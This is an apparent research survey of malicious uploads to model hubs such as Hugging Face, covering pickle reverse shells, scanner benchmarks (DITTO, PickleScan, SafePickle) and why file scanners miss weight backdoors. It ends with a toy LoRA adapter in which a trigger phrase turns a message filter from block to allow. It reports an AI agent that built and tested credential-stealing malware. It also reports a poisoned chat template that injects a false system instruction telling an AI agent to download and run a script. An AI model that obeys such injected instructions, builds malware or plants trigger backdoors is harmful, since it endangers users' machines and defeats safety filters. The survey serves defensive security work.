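| OpenCSG | none | community guidelines and optional moderation |
| Kaggle | none | cloud notebooks that run models away from the user's computer |
| PyTorch Hub | none | a prompt that asks whether the user trusts the repository |
| OpenMMLab | none | maintainers review each contribution before accepting it |

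The table may omit checks that a hub runs but doesn't describe. Even so, users of these platforms have no published results to consult before downloading.

Kaggle's notebooks protect users only while the model stays there, not if they download it and load it at home. PyTorch Hub's loading command fetches a repository from the code-sharing site GitHub, since the hub doesn't store models itself, and runs the Python code in it. Its documentation warns users that models are programs. OpenMMLab is the only platform in the table where people check everything in advance. Its size helps explain why this is feasible, since it had 16 repositories in the study, while Hugging Face has more than three million.

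*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* also examined the custom Python code that some model repositories require. Semgrep, a program that searches source code for risky patterns, found at least one in 15.9% of these repositories on ModelScope and 4.6% on Hugging Face. Most findings were careless practices, such as loading pickle files without restrictions, rather than malware. The two sites may attract different models and publishers, so the difference doesn't show that Hugging Face's scanning works.

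Neither comparison included Ollama, a service for running language models on one's own computer, or Civitai, a popular site for image models and adapters.

### Tests for weight backdoors

The checks in Hugging Face's July 2026 documentation look for code, known malware and leaked secrets. None of them tests a model or adapter for a weight backdoor. Hugging Face doesn't document running a model on test inputs or examining its weights for signs of hidden behavior. The other hubs in the two comparisons document no automated scanning.

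Protect AI and JFrog both look for what they call architectural backdoors, a term that can give the wrong impression that their scans also cover backdoors in the weights. Formats such as ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel store the network's calculation steps together with its weights. An attacker can add steps that check the input for a trigger and then change the output. A scanner can find these by inspecting the steps, much as it would inspect a program. A weight backdoor changes only the weights, so inspecting the steps would not reveal it. A LoRA adapter in safetensors format contains no calculation steps, so there are none to inspect.

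VirusTotal also lists hidden backdoors among the new threats to AI models, but on Hugging Face it only looks files up by hash, so it could recognize a backdoored adapter only if someone had already identified that exact file as malicious.

### Nvidia's planned purchase

The US Justice Department is asking how Nvidia's pending purchase of Hugging Face would affect competition, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Officials want to know whether the deal would give Nvidia control over an important route for AI models to reach users, and whether Nvidia could use that control against its rivals. Stan does not mention malware scanning among their questions.

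Neither Nvidia nor Hugging Face has announced any change in what Hugging Face scans since the purchase agreement. Huang promised to keep the platform open to every model builder and said Nvidia could help improve its safety and model evaluation, but he named no new scanner or test for backdoors. Nvidia is the site's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models, so after the purchase it would own the platform that labels its uploads. In Qin and colleagues' sample, the most popular pickle file with a "caution" label came from Nvidia.

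## What malicious uploads have been documented?

Researchers have found several hundred uploads that run unauthorized code on the computer of anyone who loads or uses them. Many were tests that other researchers published to see whether scanners would detect them. A much smaller number stole passwords or gave an attacker control of the victim's computer. Almost all known cases come from Hugging Face, and no confirmed case involves a backdoor in a model's weights.

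### The surveys of 2024

JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reports about 100 models with harmful payloads on Hugging Face in 2024, excluding false alarms. This was a year before the site adopted JFrog's scanner. But JFrog found that most "malicious" payloads on the site came from researchers or people seeking bug bounties. One of these only opened the calculator on a Mac, to prove that the file could start a program. It is therefore unclear how many of the 100 models were meant for real attacks. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that about 95% of the flagged models were PyTorch and the rest were Keras.

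The best-known of these uploads was goober2, posted by a new user called baller423. Its pickle file opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands. The connection went to an address on a South Korean research network, so the uploader may have been a researcher. Someone soon deleted the model, but the same payload reappeared under the account star23 with other addresses. One of the new model cards carried a warning not to download the model. Users reported another of the new models as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it.

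JFrog set up a honeypot to learn what the attacker wanted. It was an isolated computer with fake passwords and a data scientist's usual tools, and JFrog connected it to the attacker's server. No commands arrived, and the connection dropped after a day. JFrog still objected to the uploads because a researcher who publishes a working exploit with a real address puts strangers at risk.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) conducted a broader survey, *Models Are Codes*, with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that keeps its own copy of Hugging Face. Their tool, MalHug, extracts code from model files without running it, traces how data moves through that code (for instance, from a list of passwords to a network connection), and compares the code with known attack patterns. Hugging Face listed 760,999 models on July 12, 2024. The researchers could analyze 705,991 of them and identified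 91 as malicious, or about one in 7,800. Nearly a fifth of the repositories were empty, and excluding them raises the rate to about one in 6,300.

Of the 91 models, 76 used pickle or a close relative of it, and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. They were published between March 2022 and June 2024, with the largest shares in the last two quarters. When Zhao and colleagues read the code, they recognized some of the 91 as harmless experiments by researchers. Ten of the models came from star23 and had receiving addresses in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, which the team suspected were relay servers used to conceal the attacker's location.

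Some of the clearest cases of theft in that survey involved datasets. At the time, Hugging Face's software ran a dataset's loading script by default, and nine of the 176,386 datasets had a malicious one. One script closed the Chrome browser, decrypted its saved passwords and cookies, and sent them to a remote server. Another sent out a description of the computer and a list of its running programs. Hugging Face planned to require the user's permission before running loading scripts.

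A smaller study, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli's *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024), loaded 12,973 model files and recorded what they did. The researchers' tracer flagged 86 files, 14 of which the researchers judged malicious. Nine of the 14 had the same payload, which opened a connection to an outside computer. The others did things like listing files or opening a browser window. The rate of one malicious file in 930 is far higher than MalHug's, but it is per file instead of per model, and one payload accounts for most of it.

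Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* reports that JFrog later counted a total of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million on the site.

### Pickle files that the scanners missed

In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two Hugging Face repositories whose models opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face had not flagged either one. The uploader had packed the pickle files in 7z archives instead of the usual ZIP, which probably explains why PickleScan missed them. PyTorch's standard loading command can't open 7z archives either, so a victim would have had to unpack the file first.

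The pickle data also broke off shortly after the payload. A loader executes opcodes in order, so it would run the payload before it reached the error. ReversingLabs built its own broken file as a test, and PickleScan reported an error but not the dangerous function. ReversingLabs notified Hugging Face on January 20. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to handle broken files. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'* reported that Karlo Zanki, who analyzed the models, thought they looked more like a trial of a new technique than an active attack.

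Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes an attack with more plainly criminal methods. A suspicious account had uploaded several small PyTorch files, two only 495 bytes long. Loading one of them downloaded and started a remote access trojan for Linux. One file fetched the trojan from the same Hugging Face account, so a company watching its network would have seen only a download from a familiar site. Hugging Face was already showing a warning on the files when Rapid7 examined them.

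A malicious model uploaded to Hugging Face on March 27, 2026 got past the site's scanners. Its configuration described a version of Alibaba's Qwen2 language model that would need about 300 megabytes of weights. The weight file was 10.2 kilobytes and held no weights, only a pickle payload that opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. The uploader had used an old PyTorch packaging format that PyTorch still opened but the scanners did not handle. After three days and 108 downloads, every scanner on the site showed "no issue" or "queued", according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026).

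The file contained the attack command in plain text and was about 30,000 times too small, which was enough to identify it as a fake. The upload history shows twelve changes over two days, which suggests that the uploader was still adjusting the payload. Hugging Face removed the model within two days of the report. Nobody knows how many people loaded it, and Düzgün points out that Hugging Face's download count includes repeat downloads by the same person.

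### A survey of new uploads in 2026

Hala Ali of Virginia Commonwealth University and Andrew Case of the Volatility Foundation found the fake Qwen2 model during a larger survey. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes their tool, ModelShield, which loads and runs each model in isolation and records its system calls, the requests through which a program opens files, starts other programs or uses the network. ModelShield reports a model only if these calls match one of 195 harmful patterns, such as reading a password file and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address.

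The researchers scanned models uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026:

| Hub | Models scanned | Malicious models found |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 105,000 | 41 |
| ModelScope | 30,000 | 0 |
| Kaggle | 10,000 | 0 |

At Hugging Face's rate, the other two hubs would have had about 16 malicious models among their 40,000, but none were found. This probably has more to do with where researchers upload their tests than with where criminals upload malware. At least 24 of the 41 malicious models on Hugging Face had "bypass" in their names, as in "modelscan-bypass-timeit", and three accounts had uploaded 19 of them. People who want to show that they can evade a scanner will upload to the hub that has scanners. Ali and Case classed only two of the 41 as real-world malware. At that rate, the other hubs would be expected to have fewer than one, so finding none doesn't show that they are safer.

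Thirty-five of the 41 models had no downloads when ModelShield found them, and the other six had 424 in total. The most downloaded, with 192, was openly labeled as a test of how to bypass a scanner.

Hugging Face's scanners had flagged six of the 41 models and some of the files in a seventh. By September 2026, 12 of the models were gone and 29 were still online, including all seven with flags, so a flag evidently did not lead to removal.

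One of the seven was test-lora-weights, the second model that Ali and Case classed as real malware. It looked like a LoRA adapter, and both of its weight files were pickle files with a payload. According to *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026), loading either file started a command shell that collected the user's name, the computer's name and system version, the list of user accounts, and the environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and access keys. The payload then contacted four outside addresses over encrypted connections.

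Hugging Face had already labeled the repository unsafe when Ali reported it on May 5, 2026, but anyone could still download it, both then and in September. ModelShield recorded no downloads at the time of detection. The name suggests a test, but the behavior was that of a real theft, and the uploader's intent is unknown. The attack relied on the pickle files and did not involve the adapter's effect on a base model.

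The researchers kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face until August 19 and found 105 more malicious models, again including two that they considered real malware. One was disguised as a small text model and had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload. The other was disguised as a Llama model, searched the victim's command history for passwords, and opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face disabled the fake Llama model after the researchers reported it.

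### A fake OpenAI release

On May 7, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in the repository at the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models. The repository imitated Privacy Filter, a genuine OpenAI release, under the similar-sounding account name Open-OSS. Its uploader had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added an instruction to download the whole repository and run a script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes what followed:

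1. The script printed fake training output, so that it looked like an ordinary model loader.
2. In the background it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. The attacker could change this command at any time without touching the repository.
3. On Windows, the command downloaded a second program, which asked for administrator rights and told the built-in antivirus to ignore certain files. On Linux and Mac computers this step failed silently.
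4. The final program collected browser passwords and cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets, access keys and screenshots, and sent them to the attacker.

The attack needed no flaw in any file format, since the victim started the program by following the instructions.

The repository recorded about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered both numbers almost certainly inflated to make the repository look trustworthy. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic generation, such as a first and last name followed by three digits. The download count therefore can't be used to estimate the number of victims. The inflation may still have caused harm by lifting the repository to the top of the list, where real users would see it.

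Some accounts that had liked the repository also followed another publisher, anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same script on April 24, under names that resembled popular models. Hugging Face removed the fake filter after HiddenLayer's report.

The surveys in which people read the code found dozens or hundreds of malicious models. Protect AI's count of 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues includes harmless code and can count one model many times. The Next Web (2026) cited that count when it wrote that the problem of malicious models "has scaled", but the count can't support that conclusion.

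### Attacks without a malicious model

Criminals also use Hugging Face as ordinary storage. Satou (2026), in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, describes a malicious JavaScript package whose operator kept malware on the site and stored stolen data in private datasets there. The victims who installed the package may never have used an AI model.

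In July 2026, an attacker used an autonomous AI agent to carry out an entire intrusion into Hugging Face. An intruder with enough access could replace a trusted publisher's files, which would be worse than any upload from an unknown account. The company found no evidence that this had happened to public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

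### The cases of autumn 2026

In October, the security company Pluto Security reported that many uploads on Hugging Face impersonated Qwen2 and mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

On November 24, JFrog found a fake Llama model that an AI agent had apparently built, uploaded and tested. The agent, ARTEX, is designed for attacking computer systems and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The person directing it remains unidentified. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarizes JFrog's findings, the repository contained the attack in three places:

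- Python files, which ran if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`.
- Two pickle files with the same payload, which recent versions of PyTorch block by default.
- A chat template that tried to break out of its sandbox. The transformers library prevents this, but some model servers render templates without a sandbox.

The payload collected passwords and access keys from the computer and uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository the attacker controlled. A company's firewall would probably not stop this, because a computer that loads models has to communicate with Hugging Face anyway.

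The payload ran fourteen seconds after the upload, on the machine that had created it, because the agent was testing its own malware. The test published the agent's OpenAI key and database password, which let JFrog identify ARTEX. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a fake Mistral model with no weights and no pickle files, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. This version searched for the settings of a particular kind of model server, so the attacker may have had a specific target. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. The locations set up to receive stolen data held only the agent's own data, and JFrog knew of no victim.

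Two days later, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the first account, Mir2k, created 14 repositories on November 22. Twelve were empty and were named after models people expected soon. The other two later held "uncensored" chat models with a Windows program appended after the weights, and their templates were clean at first.

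On November 26, Mir2k replaced both templates so that the models began every answer with a line for the user to paste into PowerShell, the Windows command program. That line found the model file on the disk, extracted the appended program and started it. The program stole browser passwords and cryptocurrency, recorded keystrokes and webcam images, and mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files. Anyone who checked the templates before November 26 would have found nothing wrong, and people who downloaded the models before then received the hidden program without the line that starts it. The two models had 1,946 downloads.

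The second account, timdedid, published three identical models with a total of 482 downloads. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the models' template added a false system instruction that told an AI agent to download and run a script. This could work only if the user had given the agent permission to run commands. ThreatRoundup notes that the script was never recovered, so its purpose is unknown.

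Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that all five models were online on November 27, and that Hugging Face then disabled them, while a copy of one stayed available on Ollama.

Düzgün's count of five in 3.27 million comes from a search for poisoned chat templates and bytes hidden in GGUF files, so it is little evidence of how common malicious pickle files or Python scripts are. Only two months earlier, 29 of the malicious models that Ali and Case had listed were still on the site.

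### The cases by carrier

The carrier is the part of a repository that contains the attack. Some uploads used more than one.

| Carrier | Upload | Recorded downloads | Scanner warning when found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | goober2, 2024 | not reported | not reported | deleted |
| Pickle | two models in 7z archives, 2025 | not reported | no | removed within 24 hours |
| Pickle | PyTorch files that fetched a Linux trojan | not reported | yes | not reported |
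| Pickle | fake Qwen2 model, March 2026 | 108 | no | removed |
| Pickle | test-lora-weights, May 2026 | 0 | yes | online in September 2026 |
| Bundled script | fake OpenAI privacy filter, May 2026 | about 244,000, almost certainly inflated | not reported | removed |
| Bundled script, pickle and chat template | AI agent's fake Llama model, November 2026 | not reported | not reported | disabled the same day |
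| Bundled script | AI agent's fake Mistral model, November 2026 | not reported | no | disabled the same day |
| Chat template | three timdedid models, November 2026 | 482 | not reported | disabled |
| Chat template and appended bytes | two Mir2k models, November 2026 | 1,946 | no | disabled |
| Weights | no confirmed case | – | – | – |

Most of the early cases used pickle, while most of the later ones would have worked without it. This may be because protection against pickle payloads has improved, but it may also be because of where researchers looked. Düzgün found the poisoned templates by checking templates across the whole site, and similar ones could have gone unnoticed before.

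### The empty row

Researchers such as Lelle have built weight backdoors, but there is no confirmed case of anyone releasing one on a model hub to cause harm. Düzgün mentions a related technique from 2021 that hides an ordinary program in the least significant digits of the weights. The program doesn't change the model's behavior, and something else has to extract and start it. This technique has also appeared only in laboratory work.

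How much the absence of cases proves depends on how likely the searches were to find one. Let p be the probability, before any search, that a harmful weight backdoor exists on a hub. Let d be the probability that the searches would have found it if it did. After searches that find nothing, the probability that one exists is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a backdoor exists before anyone searches. Finding nothing lowers that chance to 9% if the searches would catch a backdoor 90% of the time, but only to 49.5% if they would catch it 2% of the time.

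The surveys in this section are closer to the second case. JFrog and MalHug looked for code in files, and Düzgün looked at templates and appended bytes. ModelShield runs the models but judges them by their system calls, which are the same whether a model's answer is sabotaged or honest. Trend Micro also considers code analysis poorly suited to finding backdoors that stay dormant until a trigger appears.

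Victims of backdoored models are also less likely to report them. Reverse shells and password-stealing malware leave evidence, such as a network address or a program on the disk. A backdoored model produces a wrong answer, which most users would blame on the usual unreliability of language models. A user who did become suspicious would still have to find the trigger and then show that the publisher had planted it on purpose.

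There are better reasons to think that weight backdoors have been rare. The criminals in these cases wanted passwords, cryptocurrency and computing power, and a code-execution payload delivers these as soon as it runs. A weight backdoor works only if the victim uses the model and the trigger later reaches it. Several of the attackers didn't include a working model at all. Whoever ran the timdedid account wanted a model that misbehaves when a certain phrase appears, but did this by editing a template, which takes a few lines of text and no training. These reasons apply only to attackers who want quick money. Someone who wanted to get past a particular company's prompt-injection filter could wait, and would have good reason to choose an attack that no hub looks for.

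## How accurate are the file scanners?

The best scanners miss very few known malicious pickle files, but most of them raise many false alarms. PickleScan, the tool behind Hugging Face's import labels, flagged more than a quarter of the clean files in a 2026 benchmark. A newer tool that examines how a file uses its imports flagged fewer than 1% of them. These figures apply only to pickle files, not to chat templates or Python scripts.

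### Three ways to judge an import

Some scanners, including Protect AI's open-source ModelScan, check files against a list of forbidden imports, such as `exec`, and flag any file that names one. ModelScan misses dangerous functions that are not on its list, and Trail of Bits argues that nobody can complete such a list because it would have to cover practically every Python library. To demonstrate the gap, Trail of Bits uploaded a test file to Hugging Face with an import that could swap the model for an attacker's, and the site's scanners did not flag it.

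Some scanners use a list of permitted imports and flag everything else. This catches any unknown function, but it also causes a false alarm when a clean model needs an unusual one. Fickling, made by Trail of Bits, uses this design. PickleScan combines a list of permitted imports with a list of forbidden ones.

Other scanners analyze which arguments a file passes to an imported function and what it does with the result. JFrog's scanner and DITTO, built by Qin and colleagues, do this.

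`getattr` can fetch either a model's own function or `os.system`, so a scanner that looks only for the name `getattr` must flag both uses or neither. JFrog cites a harmless use in a test file on Hugging Face, where `getattr(Detect, 'forward')` fetches the function that an image-recognition model uses to process a picture. The file's name indicates that any detection is a false positive, but the site's scanners still labeled it unsafe. In March 2025, JFrog examined all the models that Hugging Face's pickle scan had labeled "unsafe" and concluded that more than 96% of them were harmless. That figure is the share of alarms that were false, not a false positive rate, and it comes from a competing vendor. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, the site's page about JFrog's tool, also states that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

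Scanners that judge functions by name also miss some malicious models. JFrog found a model labeled safe that called a little-known function from the transformers library. The function looked harmless, but it downloaded and loaded a second, malicious model.

### How common pickle still is

In March 2025, 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files, according to Kellas and colleagues. Qin and colleagues later found 9,544 pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026.

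The two figures aren't directly comparable because Kellas and colleagues included repositories of any age and identified pickle by file extension, while Qin and colleagues looked only at new repositories and checked doubtful files individually. But the gap is large enough to suggest that most publishers of popular new models have stopped using pickle. Some large organizations still use it, including OpenAI, whose pickle file was the most popular in the newer sample, with 7.2 million downloads a month. Old files also stay in use. In 2025, repositories with pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month.

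Qin and colleagues manually inspected the 685 pickle files without a valid Hugging Face result and the 21 labeled "unsafe". They found nothing malicious, which gave them 706 clean files for testing scanners.

PickleScan flagged 177 of the 706 clean files, or 25%. These include the 21 files that Hugging Face had labeled "unsafe" using PickleScan itself, but the rate is still 23% without them. Many of these alarms probably correspond to "caution" on the website, since Hugging Face labels so few files "unsafe". Fickling flagged nearly all the clean files it could read. ModelScan flagged only the 21 "unsafe" files, most of which were image-recognition models that used `getattr` harmlessly. However, it failed to read about 30% of the test files.

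### How DITTO works

DITTO processes a file in three steps:

1. It starts the loading function that the user would normally call, such as PyTorch's, and lets it find the pickle data in the file. DITTO takes over before any of the data runs.
2. It goes through the opcodes in order and imitates the routine ones. It does not carry out imports outside PyTorch's permitted list or calls that involve them. Instead, it puts a placeholder on the stack that records what the file tried to do and which earlier steps this depended on.
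3. It traces each sensitive step back through the steps it depends on, discards everything else, and gives the remainder to a language model. The language model describes how the file uses each import and judges the file "likely benign" or "likely malicious".

One malicious file on Hugging Face produced a record of 258 steps. DITTO reduced the record to two steps: importing `eval`, which runs text as code, and calling it on text that the attacker supplied. Across the benchmark, this trimming cut the language model's average input by 89%. Without trimming, false alarms rose from 7 to 50, so the irrelevant detail made the model less accurate as well as slower.

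### The benchmark results

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO and three existing scanners on 959 clean and 92 malicious files. DITTO's figures are averages over three runs because its language model can produce different outputs for the same input.

| Scanner | Design | Files it could read | Clean files flagged | Malicious files missed | F1 | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | forbidden list | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
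| PickleScan | both lists | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | permitted list | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | usage analysis | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.21 |

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

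F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ModelScan's published rates imply that it caught 76 malicious files, missed 7 and flagged 37 clean ones. That gives it a precision of 0.67 (76/113), a recall of 0.92 (76/83) and an F1 of 0.78. PickleScan missed none of the malicious files it read, but about three quarters of its alarms were false, so its F1 was 0.38.

The error rates and F1 scores leave out files that a scanner couldn't read. This makes ModelScan look more accurate, because it couldn't read nine of the 92 malicious files. If those count as misses, its detection rate drops from 92% to 83% and its F1 score falls to 0.74. PickleScan's 0% miss rate also leaves out at least seven malicious files.

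Of DITTO's 20 false alarms over the three runs, 13 occurred because the record held too little information to show that a step was harmless. In the other seven, the language model correctly described the file as harmless in its explanation but still classified it as malicious.

DITTO's accuracy depended heavily on the language model it used. The main results come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DITTO made no errors. With GPT-4.1 nano, it raised three false alarms and missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Qin and colleagues describe those 24 as obvious demonstrations, such as files that run a command to print a message. Whether such files count as malicious depends partly on the definition, which a hub would have to settle before relying on any of these error rates.

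An attacker could also put text in the file that tells the language model to ignore the danger. Qin and colleagues tried one such message, hidden among more than 800 harmless steps, and DITTO still flagged the file. A single attempt is weak evidence that DITTO would resist attackers who can keep trying different wordings.

### What the benchmark cannot show

DITTO's perfect detection rate on the benchmark does not guarantee that it would detect a new kind of attack. Of the benchmark's 92 malicious files, 83 come from the collection that Kellas and colleagues assembled. Nearly all of those were included because an earlier scanner had detected them on Hugging Face, and malware that every earlier scanner missed could not have been included this way. Qin and colleagues made the other nine files to reproduce weaknesses in existing scanners, and they designed DITTO to fix those weaknesses.

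The clean files are not a random sample either. Most are files that Hugging Face had failed to scan, and these files may be more unusual than the average upload.

F1 also depends on the share of files that are malicious. About one file in 11 in the benchmark is malicious, compared with 41 of the 105,000 new Hugging Face models that Ali and Case scanned. Suppose a hub receives 100,000 pickle files and 40 are malicious. With the benchmark's error rates, DITTO would catch all 40 but also flag about 700 clean files, so only one alarm in 19 would be real and its F1 would fall from 0.966 to about 0.10. A hub could have people check those 740 alarms, but PickleScan would flag about 28,700 clean files, which is too many to check by hand.

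### Fickling's permitted list

Fickling's near-total false alarm rate contrasts sharply with the results Trail of Bits published in September 2025. The company had built a new list of permitted imports for machine learning by examining the imports in 3,000 pickle files from Hugging Face's most popular repositories. An import could go on the list only if it could not run code, read or change parts of an object, reach other Python objects, or start another round of deserialization.

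Trail of Bits tested Fickling's list on clean files from Hugging Face and on malicious files it made by inserting payloads into clean ones. Fickling caught 100% of the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones. The files used to build the list also came from Hugging Face, so Fickling might raise more false alarms on models from elsewhere.

The contrast probably arises because Fickling offers two checks. Its page on PyPI, Python's package index, describes the machine-learning list separately from a generic check for malicious files. Qin and colleagues report that the list they tested permitted only a few built-in items such as `set` and `bool`, so they probably used the generic check. Their result is consistent with the 99% figure and shows that a permitted list is nearly useless on model files unless someone tailors it to them.

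### SafePickle's learned classifier

Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, tried to avoid lists with a tool that doesn't use the names of imports. It counts how often each opcode occurs in a file and divides by the total number of opcodes, so a file in which 30 of 1,000 opcodes are REDUCE gets 0.03 for that opcode. A random forest, a standard machine learning method, then learns from labeled examples which proportions are typical of malicious files.

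The researchers collected 648 clean and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face, trained the classifier on some of them and tested it on the rest. It caught 87.5% of the malicious files and passed 96.9% of the clean ones. These percentages match 14 of 16 malicious files and 126 of 130 clean ones, so one more miss would have lowered the detection rate by about six percentage points.

SafePickle's scanner has an F1 of 0.82 for recognizing malicious files, against 0.63 for the best existing scanner. *SafePickle* reports a wider gap because it compares that 0.63 with 0.90, the average of its own scanner's scores for recognizing malicious files and clean ones.

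The classifier did much worse on files from another source. When Ohayon and colleagues tested it on the collection from the PickleBall study, it caught 93% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the clean ones, apparently because many of the clean files looked different from those in its training data. Those rates imply an F1 of about 0.59 for malicious files, although the paper reports 0.81. PickleScan scored 0.87 on the same collection.

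SafePickle also caught all nine files that the researchers had packed in unusual ways to defeat scanners. The test included no clean files packed in the same ways, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would have passed them. The researchers also didn't test whether an attacker could deliberately alter the opcode proportions. The classifier's main advantage is speed. It takes less than a millisecond per file, so a hub could use it to decide which files to examine first.

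Results for the existing scanners also vary between studies. Ohayon and colleagues report that ModelScan flagged every clean file in the PickleBall collection, but Kellas and colleagues, who assembled that collection, found that it flagged only 16 of 252. The files were nearly the same, so the studies must have used different versions or settings, or counted warnings differently. A published error rate therefore depends on the test setup as well as the scanner.

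### Why scanners miss malicious files

Many misses happen because a scanner reads a file differently from the program that loads it. A model file can be an archive inside another archive, and loading programs accept many variants, including some that are old or damaged. A scanner with its own code for unpacking files may find no pickle data where the loading program finds some. All three existing scanners failed to read seven malicious test files that ordinary loading functions opened. The fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 got past Hugging Face's scanners in a similar way.

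DITTO avoids this by letting the real loading function find the data. This works only if DITTO runs the same function the user does. By default it chooses one based on the file's extension, which can be wrong.

Lists of forbidden functions are also incomplete. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan missed nine of 84 malicious files. Five used functions that were not on its list, and three loaded their payload from somewhere else. It missed the ninth because it stopped reading the file too early.

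Running a file in isolation and watching its behavior avoids disagreements about how to read it, but the tool still has to recognize harmful behavior. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* used such a tool, which looked for signs such as network connections and newly started programs. In a test by Kellas and colleagues, it missed 40 of the 84 malicious files, largely because it ignored harmful file reads and writes. The tool's makers had found no misses when they checked 383 random models by hand, but malicious files were so rare in their study that a sample of that size would usually contain none.

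### How far the problem is solvable

Detecting malicious code is hard in general because a program's behavior may not be determined until it runs. Pickle's own instructions are much more limited. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) points out that the pickle virtual machine has no conditions, loops or arithmetic, and that a file can't rewrite its own instructions. There are only 68 opcodes, and a file's instructions run in order. An attacker therefore can't hide a dangerous import in a branch of the pickle file that runs only on certain days or computers.

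Every dangerous operation must appear in the file as an import, a call or a change to an existing object. A tool that locates all the pickle data and follows every opcode will find each of these operations. Hugging Face makes the narrower claim that a file that uses `eval` always leaves a trace of the import.

A scanner may be unable to predict what a function call in a file will do, because the function is ordinary Python code, with conditions and loops, and can download more code. Even importing a module runs any code at its top level. But the scanner can always detect the call and refuse it unless someone has checked the function. In 2021 Trail of Bits wrote that there was no guaranteed way to load an untrusted pickle file safely. By 2025 it had concluded that allowing only a list of strictly harmless imports blocks every known technique.

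Most of the remaining work is sorting out false alarms. At 4.2 seconds per file, DITTO could scan the 9,544 pickle files from a year's popular new repositories in about 11 hours on one laptop. If its error rate held, it would flag about 67 clean files, few enough for people to check by hand. A hub could also ask the publishers of those files to convert them to safetensors. None of this requires a scientific breakthrough, but scanner developers would have to keep up with every file variant that loading programs accept.

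This reasoning doesn't apply to the Python files in a repository, which can contain conditions and loops. A script can therefore run harmlessly during a scan and attack later. The fake OpenAI release of May 2026 could have done this because it fetched its command from the internet.

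## Why can file scanners not see a backdoor in the weights?

File scanners look for instructions, and a backdoor in the weights doesn't contain any. It consists of ordinary numbers stored where the format expects numbers, and they do harm only when the model multiplies them by a particular input.

### A toy adapter

Take a message filter like Lelle's, reduced to a single layer that reads three features of each message. The first feature measures how hostile the message looks, and the second measures how much it looks like an ordinary request. The third is 1 if the message contains a certain phrase and 0 if it doesn't. The layer computes a "block" score and an "allow" score, and the higher one wins. Its weight matrix is

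W = [[2, 0, 0], [0, 2, 0]]

The block score is twice the first feature, and the allow score is twice the second. The third column contains only zeros, so the phrase has no effect.

An attacker now publishes a rank-1 adapter with A = (0, 0, 1) and B = (0, 5), where B is a column and the scaling factor is 1. The weight update is

ΔW = BA = [[0, 0, 0], [0, 0, 5]]

This adds 5 to the allow score whenever the phrase is present. A second publisher, whose users complain that the filter blocks too many ordinary requests, offers them an adapter with the same B and A = (0, 1, 0). This second adapter adds 5 to the allow score for each unit of the second feature, and the phrase has no effect.

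| Message | Features | Base layer | Malicious adapter | Benign adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hostile | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0), block | (2, 0), block | (2, 0), block |
| ordinary | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2), allow | (0, 2), allow | (0, 7), allow |
| hostile, with the phrase | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 0), block | (2, 5), allow | (2, 0), block |
| very hostile, phrased as a request | (2, 1, 0) | (4, 2), block | (4, 2), block | (4, 7), allow |

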